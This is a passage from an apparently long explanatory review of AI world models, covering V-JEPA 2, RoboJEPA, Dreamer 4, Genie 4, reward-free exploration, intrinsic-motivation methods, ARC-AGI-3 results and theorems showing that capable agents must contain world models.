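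The next-frame method has a more basic limitation. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that a target made from a single frame cannot contain velocity, whatever the encoder, because a still image shows only one instant. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, so its targets lack velocity. It can still estimate motion by comparing earlier frames, but the planner can't tell from a photograph of a paperclip in cell five whether the clip should stop there or slide through. The paper's remedy is to represent position and motion in separate parts of the code, which also improved planning.

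### More robots and a single goal image

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (October 2026) extended the method to 6,692 hours of robot activity, more than a hundred times what V-JEPA 2-AC used. The data came from 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot, and amounts to 15,022 hours of video if every camera is counted separately. The researchers kept the encoder frozen and trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters.

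The prediction error on held-out recordings followed a formula,

L(C) = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E,

where C is the computing power spent on training, E is an error that more computing can't remove, and the other constants come from fitting the curve. RoboJEPA's predictor gives a single answer and trains on absolute error, so some of E could come from chance events. On the desk, failed drags alone would leave an average error of 0.1 on every drag.

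A low prediction error doesn't guarantee good planning, since a network could get better at predicting the background and still fail to predict the gripper. Zholus and colleagues therefore also tested planning, in more than 50,000 episodes on real and simulated robots. They found that success rose with computing power and was closely correlated with prediction error. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters solved tasks that involved objects and required planning beyond the next obvious move. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

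A single image of the final state was now enough to specify each task, even tasks that needed longer plans. This removes some of the human help that V-JEPA 2 received. The robot recordings are still a large human contribution, and they cover only the kinds of manipulation that people chose to record.

### Predicting the next frame

Dreamer 4 combines reconstruction with next-frame prediction. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft recorded by paid players (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The recordings included the screen, every mouse and keyboard action, and a log of game events. Unlike DreamerV3, the agent never interacted with the game during training.

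In the first phase, a network with 400 million parameters learned to compress frames into codes and rebuild them, with up to 90% of the image patches hidden. A second network, with 1.6 billion parameters, then learned to predict each frame's code from earlier frames and actions. Hafner and colleagues added noise to the codes and trained this network to restore the originals. To generate a frame, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it in four passes. Different noise can produce different futures, so a model of this type can represent a drag that fails one time in ten.

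The loss rewards realistic frames, including details that are irrelevant to any task. It gives little weight to events that are rare in the recordings, for the reason given in Li and Teng's analysis. The network also receives only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so it can lose track of anything that has been out of view for longer.

To test the model before adding any task, the researchers had a person play inside it. The player tried 16 activities, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. In Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, the player completed five. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. It had apparently learned more about what Minecraft usually looks like than about what a player's actions do.

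Hafner and colleagues also tested how much of this knowledge requires recorded actions. They trained models on all the video but removed the actions from most of it. They scored each model on a scale from 0%, for a model trained with no actions, to 100%, for a model trained with all of them. A model trained with 100 hours of actions scored 85% on pixel accuracy and 100% on visual structure. One trained with ten hours scored 53% and 75%. In another test, the recorded actions came only from Minecraft's ordinary landscapes, and the model saw the game's two other dimensions only in video. It still scored 76% and 80% in those dimensions.

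This supports the approach in V-JEPA 2, which gets most of its knowledge from video and uses a small amount of interaction to connect that knowledge to actions. Minecraft is a favourable case because the keys do the same thing everywhere in the game, whereas different robots respond differently to the same command.

### Where Dreamer 4's task enters

The second phase added 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a pickaxe. The game's event log supplied a reward whenever a player completed a task. The network learned to imitate the players' actions and predict the rewards while still predicting frames.

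Hafner and colleagues took two precautions to keep the task from biasing the world model. The part of the network that predicts frames had no access to the task label. They also trained frame prediction on ordinary stretches of play instead of clips selected because a player had succeeded, since a model trained only on successes would predict success too often. The task could still bias the model, because imitation and reward prediction also adjusted the weights of the shared network.

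In the third phase, the researchers froze the network and improved the policy by reinforcement learning on predicted frames and rewards. A penalty kept the policy close to the one learned by imitating human players. At test time, the agent also received a fixed sequence of 25 instructions, from mining logs to mining diamonds.

Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long episodes in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in 90.1% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29.0%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Before the third phase of training, the figures were 89.4%, 16.9% and zero. A policy trained from scratch by imitation, without a world model, made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes. Learning to predict the game therefore helped the policy a great deal, although part of the advantage may come from the extra recordings used to train the world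 model.

The table shows what people supplied at each stage of V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4.

| Stage | Human recordings | Actions | Task labels, goals or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2: video training | Internet video | None | None in the loss, but activity datasets guided the selection |
| V-JEPA 2: robot training | Under 62 hours of remote control | Yes | None |
| V-JEPA 2: use | Photographs of desired results | Chosen by the planner | One goal image, or three for pick-and-place |
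| Dreamer 4: world model | 2,541 hours of play | Yes | None |
| Dreamer 4: imitation | The same play | Yes, as examples to copy | 20 task labels, with rewards from the event log |
| Dreamer 4: practice in the model | Starting frames from recorded play | Chosen by the policy | Predicted rewards |
| Dreamer 4: use | None | Chosen by the policy | 25 instructions in a fixed order |

V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 both learned to predict before anyone gave them a task. V-JEPA 2 then needed no reward, because its planner could compare predicted codes with a photograph of the goal. Dreamer 4 relied on rewards, human examples and a list of steps, because a photograph could hardly specify a 20-minute search for a diamond in a world nobody has seen.

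### Video worlds that respond to a user

Several companies now sell or test video models that respond to a user's actions. Runway, an AI video company, released its interactive model GWM Worlds 2 some months before Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Genie 4 users can explore a scene made from a text or image prompt, and change the weather or add people and objects while it runs, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. Genie 4 first went to a small group of testers. On 18 November, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use it.

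A scene in Genie 4 stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3 and much longer than Dreamer 4's 9.6 seconds. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* notes that this is short for a game or a long training run, and that details can still drift. Google DeepMind also claims to have improved collisions and aerodynamics.

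Such claims are hard to compare with V-JEPA 2's results, because a video can look right and still be wrong about the effects of an action, as with Oasis's imaginary buildings. A more direct test is to plan or train a policy inside the model and then act in the real environment. Google DeepMind took a step toward this in an experiment where Gemini 4 Argon, its latest large language model, split robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. The language model supplied the task, and the video model predicted the consequences.

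### Do language models already have a world model?

A language model also learns by predicting the next item in a sequence, and its objective contains no task in the physical world. Researchers disagree about whether this gives it a usable model of that world.

In a July 2026 talk, Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the developers of V-JEPA 2, said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He accepts that language models are useful and handle symbols well, but his new company, AMI, builds world models instead.

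LeCun's argument is most convincing about physical detail. People write that a magnet pulled a paperclip across a desk, but rarely how far the clip lagged behind or at what angle it came loose. A robot needs such information many times a minute. The best current support for his position is that systems trained on video and robot data, such as RoboJEPA, can predict movements well enough to plan them on real hardware. This shows that his alternative works for short manipulation tasks, but not that a language model would fail at them.

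*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the opposing argument that predicting the next word can train several kinds of prediction at once, because text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. To complete "She switched on the magnet and moved it right, and the clip…", a model has to predict the effect of an action. To complete "The clip had moved, because she…", it has to infer the action from the effect. To complete "She wanted the clip at the far end, so she…", it has to choose an action for a goal. Zhu adds that training through interaction can strengthen what a model has learned from text.

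There is evidence that this knowledge helps with action. Voyager, an agent built on a language model, obtained Minecraft items about as advanced as DreamerV3's, according to Hafner and colleagues. A hand-built software layer turned its high-level commands into movements. So the language model could provide usable knowledge of which items lead to which, while programmers provided the physical control. Gemini 4 Argon played a similar role in the more recent Genie 4 experiment.

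In a closer comparison from the Dreamer 4 experiments, Hafner and colleagues trained Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, to imitate the Minecraft players. It made an iron pickaxe in 11.2% of episodes, compared with 0.6% for imitation from scratch, so general pretraining had clearly taught it something useful for control. Imitation starting from Dreamer 4's world model reached 16.9%, even though Gemma 3 had been trained with much more data and computing power. For this game, a few thousand hours of directly relevant video helped more than a vast amount of general material.

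That result can't settle the dispute in LeCun's favour, because Gemma 3 dates from 2025 and more capable models have since appeared. Gemma 3's success also doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone, because it was trained on images too. A fair test would give a current language model and a video-trained predictor the same robot recordings and goals, with no hand-built control layer for either.

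The two sides may also mean different things by a usable model. Working out which tool to make before mining iron requires a model of events, which text describes well. Gripping a cup by its rim requires a model of motion over a few centimetres. V-JEPA 2 could predict this motion, but people had to divide pick-and-place into three goals for it. Voyager could work out the order of steps but relied on movements that people had programmed.

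## Can a learner gather the right experience without a task?

V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 learned the effects of actions from recordings of people doing tasks. Such recordings can leave out whole kinds of action, just as a desk learner that aims only for cell five never drags the clip to the left. A learned model is reliable only for actions whose effects appear in its data, or for those similar enough for it to generalise.

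Planning makes this problem worse. A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick plans whose results the model overestimates. If the model wrongly predicted that flipping the switch throws the clip straight into cell one, the planner would choose that flip whenever someone wanted the clip there. A learner that can act would discover the mistake on its first attempt, but one with only a fixed set of recordings would keep making it.

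Random actions were enough to explore the desk, but they fail in larger environments. Suppose a drawer opens only after a particular sequence of 20 actions, with three choices at each step. A random sequence opens it about once in 3.5 billion attempts, so the learner will almost certainly never find out what is inside.

### One exploration phase for every later task

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies how a learner should explore if it will find out its task only afterwards. The environment has S states and A actions, and the learner acts in episodes of H steps. In the exploration phase, it records states and actions but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It is given a reward function, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and must use its records to compute a policy whose expected total reward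 is within ε of the best possible. The same records must work for any number of reward functions, even ones chosen by an adversary.

The algorithm first learns how to reach every state. For each state and each step of the episode, it sets a temporary target, with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. An existing reinforcement learning method then finds policies that reach the target. The desk has 50 states, so ten-step episodes would give 500 targets. At its target, each policy picks an action at random, so that every action can be tried. The algorithm then repeatedly draws a policy from the collection, runs it for an episode and records what happens. Finally, it estimates the transition function by counting, as the desk learner did.

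Some states are too hard to reach to study properly, but the learner can ignore them and lose little reward. Suppose no policy reaches a certain state at a certain step with probability above δ. At most H reward is available from there, so ignoring the state at that step loses at most δH in expected reward. There are SH combinations of state and step, so ignoring all the unlikely ones loses at most SH × δH. Jin and colleagues set δ to ε/(2SH²), which keeps the total loss to at most ε/2. In the desk example, with H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold δ is one in 100,000.

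The number of exploration episodes that the algorithm needs is at most of order

H⁵S²A / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less when ε is small. Doubling the number of actions doubles this figure, and doubling the number of states quadruples it. Doubling the horizon H multiplies it by 32. Jin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least order H²S²A / ε² episodes in the worst case, so the growth with states and actions is unavoidable, but their algorithm may use more episodes than necessary when the horizon is long.

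A learner that knows its reward from the start needs only on the order of H²SA / ε² episodes. A learner that doesn't know the task therefore needs S times as many, or 50 times as many on the desk. With one known reward, the learner only has to estimate a single number for each action, the future reward it leads to. To be ready for any reward, it has to estimate the probabilities of all S possible next states.

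These formulas describe how the required experience grows, but they are poor estimates of how much a particular learner needs. For the desk, H⁵S²A / ε² comes to 75 billion episodes, whereas 15,000 well-chosen actions would give a good table. The gap arises because the guarantee has to cover the hardest possible 50-state world, while almost everything on the desk happens with certainty.

The learner needs much of this experience because it is preparing for every possible task. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method for when the planning phase will involve only N reward functions. The extra factor of S, the number of states, then becomes the logarithm of N, which is about 7 for a thousand tasks. In a world with millions of states, the learner needs far less experience, even though it still explores without seeing any rewards.

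Larger worlds also need a method that generalises between states. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) keeps the two phases but replaces the table with linear formulas. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, by Rigter, Jiang and Posner, considers learned models with latent states. It shows that the model's worst prediction errors limit how badly an ideal planner can do on any later task. Their method therefore collects more data in environments where the model is most uncertain.

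### Three ways to reward exploration

*Intrinsic motivation* is a signal that rewards informative experience instead of the outcome of a task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) sorts these signals into three families: curiosity, entropy and competency. In the formulas below, φ is the learner's internal description of a state, as a list of numbers.

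Curiosity rewards surprise, uncertainty or progress in prediction. The simplest version uses a predictor f that takes the present description and the action, and it pays the learner the size of the error:

r = ‖φ(next) − f(φ, a)‖.

On the desk, the first drag would earn a high reward because the predictor has had no earlier drags to learn from. Once the predictor has learned that moving a switched-off magnet doesn't move the clip, those moves earn no reward.

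Entropy methods reward visits to states unlike those the learner has already seen. One procedure stores descriptions of past states, finds the k-th nearest of them to the new state, and pays the distance:

r = ‖φ − φ(k-th nearest)‖.

A large distance means the learner has rarely been near this state. The learner earns the reward even if it could have predicted the state perfectly.

Competency methods reward reliable control over what happens. In a method called DIAYN, the agent draws a random skill number z at the start of an episode and acts according to it. A second network, q, looks at the resulting states and tries to guess the number. The reward is

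r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With 50 equally likely skills, a guess at chance level earns zero. If q gives the right skill a probability of 0.8, the reward is ln(0.8/0.02), or about 3.7. The agent does well when each skill produces a recognisable outcome, such as leaving the clip in a different cell.

### The noise trap

Prediction error has a serious weakness as a reward, because it can stay high for random events. Suppose the desk also has a small display that shows a new random digit from 0 to 9 whenever the magnet hangs over cell one. The best single prediction is 4.5, and no amount of experience will reduce its average squared error below 8.25. A magnet drag that fails one time in ten has an average squared error of only 0.09 once the learner knows the odds. A learner rewarded for squared prediction error will therefore keep the magnet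 over cell one indefinitely.

The learner needs to distinguish what it doesn't know yet from what nobody could predict. The *disagreement* method does this with several predictors. Keller and colleagues train five, each on its own random resample of the learner's experience, and use the variance of their predictions as the reward. After n digits from the display, all five predict something close to 4.5, and the variance between them is roughly 8.25/n. If the learner has never dragged the clip left, the five might predict that it will end up in cells 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which has a variance of 0.56. After about 15 digits, the display is less rewarding than the drag, so the learner moves on to the drag.

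This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The display still attracts the learner at first, and the predictions of large networks that memorise their data can keep differing on noise for much longer than this calculation suggests. The predictors can also share a mistake. If all five wrongly predict the same outcome for a leftward drag, the learner has no reason to try it.

Another remedy is to reward improvement. γ-Progress does this by comparing the predictor's error with that of a slowly updated older copy. On the digits, both errors are about 8.25, so the reward is close to zero. Entropy methods are vulnerable to a display of endless new pictures, since each picture is a state the learner hasn't seen. Competency methods have some protection, because the agent can't use random digits to make its skills recognisable.

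### Is curiosity just another goal?

One could object that none of this removes the programmed goal, because the learner still maximises a formula the designer wrote. The reward-free algorithm even pursues hundreds of specific outcomes, one after another.

Unlike a prediction loss, curiosity changes how the learner acts on the desk, but it doesn't specify where the clip should end up. The reward-free algorithm pursues every state in turn and keeps only a set of records for planning. The prediction-error formula refers to the learner's own errors, so a designer can use it on a desk, a robot or a video game without knowing what objects are involved. Neither method requires anyone to specify what the model is for.

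The objection is stronger when it comes to details. Someone has to choose the description φ, and that choice determines which differences the learner notices. If φ were the raw camera image, a small clip would count as little here as it does in an image-prediction loss. Designers can therefore encode some of their expectations without mentioning a task. An agent that stays curious after it receives a task would also have two objectives that could conflict. Keller and colleagues avoid this by training separate policies for exploration and tasks.

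### Twenty-four motivations in one agent

In November 2026, Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic objectives (nine based on curiosity, four on entropy and eleven on competency). They tested each one in the same DreamerV3 agent, whose world model learns to reconstruct observations, and also tried two versions that learn without reconstruction. The exploration policy chose the actions in the real environment and learned from the intrinsic reward in 15-step futures generated by the world model. The task policy also learned in generated futures, but from predicted task rewards.

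The researchers prevented both kinds of reward from adjusting the world model directly, so an intrinsic objective could influence the model only through the experience it led the agent to collect. This separation is stricter than in the original DreamerV3, where errors in predicting reward helped shape the code. The agents still had some exposure to the tasks, because the environment supplied task rewards during exploration and a separate predictor learned them so that the task policy could practise.

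The first test covered 25 control tasks with simulated bodies, such as making a two-legged walker run. The agents received readings from body sensors and explored for a million steps. Keller and colleagues then compared each task policy with an agent that had trained on the task itself, and many of the intrinsic methods matched that agent. For control problems of this size, an agent can collect the experience it needs without pursuing the task.

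Craftax, a survival and crafting game, was much harder. The agents saw only images and explored for five million steps. The best method, the simple prediction-error reward, reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Many entropy and competency methods that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks did not beat it here. The success of prediction error suggests that the noise trap was not a major obstacle in this game, though none of the experiments were designed to test for it.

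Agents could still learn to control the walker from images, so images alone probably don't explain the drop. Keller and colleagues point to the game's structure. To craft a stone pickaxe, an agent must find resources and combine them in the right order over a long stretch of play. An agent that never gets past the early stages while exploring collects no data about the later ones.

They also tested whether one model could serve several tasks. Agents explored for a million steps in the walker's standing environment, and the researchers then trained policies for standing, walking and running inside each model. For comparison, they used a model trained on data from an agent that was learning to stand. The two-joint arm raised a similar question, since data from a goal-directed policy produced a distorted code. Curiosity gave the best results for walking and running.

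Results were more mixed in a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. One curiosity method succeeded every time at the microwave task, but no method solved the hinged-cabinet task. Only one method succeeded at the bottom-burner task, in 20% of trials.

### Learning a task faster

A world model that is not good enough to use immediately may still help an agent learn. To test this, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced every component that had learned about the task. They then trained the agent on the task, for 200,000 steps in running and 500,000 in Craftax, and compared it with an agent trained from scratch. The gains below are averages over nine settings, in percentage points of a task-trained agent's score.

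| Method | Family | What it rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Curiosity | Curiosity | Error in predicting the next state | +17.7 |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | Variance among five predictors | +19.8 |
| Random network distillation | Curiosity | Error in predicting a fixed random network's output | +20.1 |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | The same error, multiplied by novelty within the recent sequence | +23.8 |
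| APT variant | Entropy | Distance to the 16 nearest stored states | −1.7 |
| Proto-RL | Entropy | Distance to the third-nearest state, in learned features | +25.8 |

Random network distillation uses one network's error in predicting another network's output as a rough measure of novelty, because the error is high for unfamiliar inputs and falls with repetition. The two entropy methods reward similar things but use different features, and their results differ by almost 28 points. This supports the earlier worry that the choice of φ matters a great deal.

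Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity with image reconstruction is the strongest combination overall. That ranking is less reliable than the individual results. They represented each family by its four best methods, which excluded the five weakest of the nine curiosity methods but none of the four entropy methods. They also used the same results to choose the methods and to compare them. Four of the six settings in the ranking used the walker. Proto-RL, an entropy method, did as well on average as any curiosity method in the table.

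The largest benefit was on Craftax. After 500,000 steps of practice, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for learning from scratch. An agent without the pretrained model needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score. But the exploration took five million steps, so learning a single task from scratch would have taken fewer steps in total. If a second task in the same world benefited equally, the two tasks would take 6 million steps in total with exploration, compared with 6.2 million from scratch.

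### Too much practice in imagination

Once an agent has a world model, extra practice inside it seems to require only computing time. Keller and colleagues compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 rounds of policy training inside the model, before any practice on the real task. For the walker with image inputs, more practice inside the model improved both initial performance and later adaptation.

In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 rounds improved the initial performance but made later learning worse. At 500,000 rounds the initial performance no longer improved, and later learning suffered much more. (The longest training also differed in another way, because those policies came from the exploration phase, while the others started fresh.)

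The researchers suggest that the model was accurate about familiar situations but inaccurate about the ones needed for further progress. A policy that practises only in such a model keeps repeating familiar behaviour when it moves to the real game, so it collects little of the experience that would correct the model. An agent could avoid some of this by returning to the real environment sooner, but it would need to recognise where its model is unreliable.

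### Games without instructions

Keller and colleagues' agents had to learn almost everything from their own exploration. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test of how quickly a system that already has a lot of general knowledge can learn an unfamiliar world. The test consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most seven controls, and nothing changes until it acts. It isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning.

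The players do have a task, however. At release, the instructions to AI systems began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Finishing a level also leads to the next one, so a player gets occasional feedback. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests whether a system can discover the rules and the goal of a game, which is different from learning a world model without a goal. A player can stop exploring once it has learned how to win, even if it doesn't understand the rest of the game.

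The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. If people need 10 actions for a level and an AI system needs 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Later levels count for more. At least two of ten human testers completed each game on their first attempt.

In the April revision of the paper, the best frontier score at the March 2026 release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Systematic exploration had done fairly well on an earlier preview. The winner of the 2025 preview competition trained a network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58%. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, used no training. Their program kept a map of the states it had visited and the actions it had tried, and solved a median of 30 of the preview's 52 levels. Keeping track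 of what one has tried clearly helps, though such a search can use far more actions than a person would.

By 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. With an interface that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns, Astra's best score was 99.9%, and at its highest reasoning setting it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

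Astra's notes provide some evidence of how it did this. It wrote down the positions of objects, the rules for how they interact, and its plans in a compact notation it made up for each game. When ARC Prize gave it a tool for running code, it built small simulations of the games and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. These are explicit world models, and nobody had told Astra what they should contain.

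But Astra and the other systems had already been trained on human data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits advances in reinforcement learning and in pre-training, which exposes a language model to a vast amount of human writing. Evidence also suggests that some frontier models had seen material from the earlier ARC puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numerical colour code correctly in its reasoning, even though the prompt, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. The newer games were designed to differ from public examples, but they still rely on familiar ideas such as objects, gravity and agents with goals.

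The scores therefore measure how quickly a well-prepared learner can model a small new world. The games are also deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, so a player never has to work out whether a surprise is random or something it could learn to predict.

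## Do agents trained on tasks learn a world model anyway?

Most reinforcement learning agents learn from the rewards of a task, and many are *model-free*, meaning they have no component that predicts the future. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model of the world, because an agent in constant contact with its surroundings can look at them whenever it needs information.

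Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a varied enough set of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions, whatever its design or training. They accept that model-free agents have learned a wide range of tasks since Brooks's work, which seems to support him, but their proof also covers model-free agents that can reach varied enough goals. If so, a designer who trains an agent on enough tasks also gets a general world model.

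### What counts as a capable agent

The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and can reach any state from any other. The desk meets all these conditions. The agent's policy is deterministic and depends on both the goal and the history so far.

The simplest goals specify a set of acceptable states or actions and whether one must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these in order, such as bringing the magnet to the clip and then getting the clip into cell five. The number of sub-goals in the sequence is its *depth*, n. A composite goal offers alternatives, and the agent succeeds if it achieves any one of them. In Richens and colleagues' example, a robot can either repair a broken machine or find an engineer.

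If the best possible policy reaches a goal with probability q, an agent with *failure rate* δ must reach it with probability at least (1 − δ)q. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best policy succeeds 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Theorem 1 says that if an agent meets this standard for every composite goal up to depth n, its policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

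|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.033 at depth 500. For the magnet's drag, with P = 0.9, the error is at most 0.064 and 0.020 at the same depths.

Even an agent that usually fails must have a fairly accurate world model if it can handle very long goals. With δ = 0.9, the error bound of 0.033 requires a depth of about 4,500 instead of 500. The bound is less informative for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 50 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0067, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

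### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof includes a method for extracting the probabilities. Suppose an investigator wants to find out what an agent knows about dragging the clip to the right from cell three. The goal involves ten attempts, and before each one the agent must bring the magnet and clip back to cell three with the magnet on. The agent's first action chooses between two versions of the goal. If it moves the magnet left, the clip must follow the magnet in at most k of the ten attempts. If it flips the switch, the clip must follow in more than k. This first action doesn't affect how the drags turn out.

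A drag works nine times in ten, so the chance of more than eight successes in ten drags is 0.74, and the chance of more than nine is 0.35. The best agent therefore bets on "more than k" for every k up to eight, and on "at most k" when k is nine. The investigator sees the switch at nine and estimates the probability that a drag works as 9/10.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point. At k = 8, the wrong version would succeed at most 26% of the time, but the agent has to succeed at least 66% of the time. It can choose the wrong version and still meet its required success rate only when the two versions are almost equally likely to succeed.

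Ten attempts give a coarse estimate, because an agent that put the probability at 0.87 would also switch at nine. With 100 attempts, the two agents would switch at 90 and 87. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for getting into position and one for the outcome, so 100 attempts plus the opening action make a goal of depth 201. Competence at deeper goals therefore reveals more precise knowledge.

To recover the whole table, the investigator repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state, of which the desk has 7,500. The agent only has to be good at these test goals, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler goals are enough. The agent can choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. On the desk, it should prefer 21 successful drags in a row (probability 0.109) to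 a single failure (0.1), but prefer the failure to 22 successes (0.098). If drags worked 87% of the time, it would switch to the failure at 15 successes.

Brooks's strategy of looking at the world does not help here, because the agent must commit before the first drag. If it could practise first, it would not need to know about the drag beforehand, but it would learn the probability by practising.

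### Goals that end after one action

Richens and colleagues' second theorem concerns agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. To get the clip from cell three into cell four in one step, such an agent needs to know only that moving right is the best action, so it makes the same choice whether the drag works 90% or 30% of the time. The theorem states that even a perfect agent's choices for every goal of this kind can't be used to narrow the range of any transition probability. In the proof, every action has the same effects, so all choices are equally good and any pattern of choices is consistent with any probability.

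This separates the result from Conant and Ashby's well-known claim (1970) that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby proved only that such a regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, so a regulator that always took the same action would count as a model.

### Testing the extraction method

Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices between runs of successes and runs of failures. The table shows the average error for three maximum goal depths.

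| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The method still worked well for agents with enough experience, which suggests that good average performance may be sufficient.

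However, the agents were model-based. Each one learned a transition table from its random steps and planned with it, although the extraction method used only its choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that an agent already has, but it doesn't test whether a model-free agent would learn one from training on tasks. Increasing the depth beyond 50 made little difference, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' own mistakes about the environment.

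### Averages, chance and hidden states

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version of the theorem for average performance and allows the agent to choose at random. The proof treats each test as a bet, and shows that an agent with good average performance must usually pick the right side when the odds are clear. If one side wins with probability 0.9, an agent that picks the wrong side a fraction w of the time loses 0.89w of the best possible success rate. An agent that falls short by at most 5% on such bets can be wrong at most 5.6% of the time. When the odds are 51 to 49, even an agent that is always wrong loses only 4%, so its score reveals little about which side it picks.

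Nayebi also covers environments that the agent can't fully see. Suppose someone has moved the clip to either cell one or cell five, and a lid now hides it. The desk looks the same in both cases, so an agent without memory must make the same bet about what will appear when the lid comes off, and it will lose in one of them. Nayebi proves that an agent with a low average failure rate must have a memory that distinguishes such histories, as long as the tests include enough bets whose outcomes depend on the difference.

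A yes-or-no bet shows only whether the agent considers an event more likely than not. Nayebi recovers the actual probability by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 if the agent always chooses perfectly.

Cifuentes treats hidden states differently and finds, strangely, that the theorem holds even for an agent that sees nothing. Because the goals have no time limit, such an agent can move at random until it has made the required attempts. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, and it may reach a goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a perfect agent would not need to know the underlying world. Most practical tasks have some time pressure,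 so Nayebi's result seems more relevant to them.

Neither extension makes the model complete. Nayebi shows that even exact transition probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An agent could know how likely every drag is to succeed without knowing whether, when a drag to the right failed, a drag to the left would have worked at that same moment. More basically, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test.

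### Information without a separate model

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous list of the right action for every goal and history would make no predictions, but an investigator could work out the transition probabilities from it. Part of Brooks's claim therefore still holds, because a capable agent may have no separate representation of the world, although it needs the information that such a representation would contain.

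The desk planner can look up a row of its table, whereas anyone who wants to use an agent's model for something else first has to extract information spread across the agent's choices. But a policy and a usable predictor can share one network, since the several kinds of prediction that Zhu describes don't need separate models.

Other researchers look for world models inside the network by training a second, smaller program to read information, such as the position in a board game, from the network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the network or in the program that reads it. Their method avoids this problem but can miss knowledge that an agent has and fails to use, for example because it plans badly.

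The theorem also assumes that the agent is already competent. An agent could have acquired its knowledge by predicting video, exploring out of curiosity, or training on thousands of tasks. Richens and colleagues show that every route to general competence requires this knowledge, but not that training on tasks is a good way to get it.

### Training on a single reward

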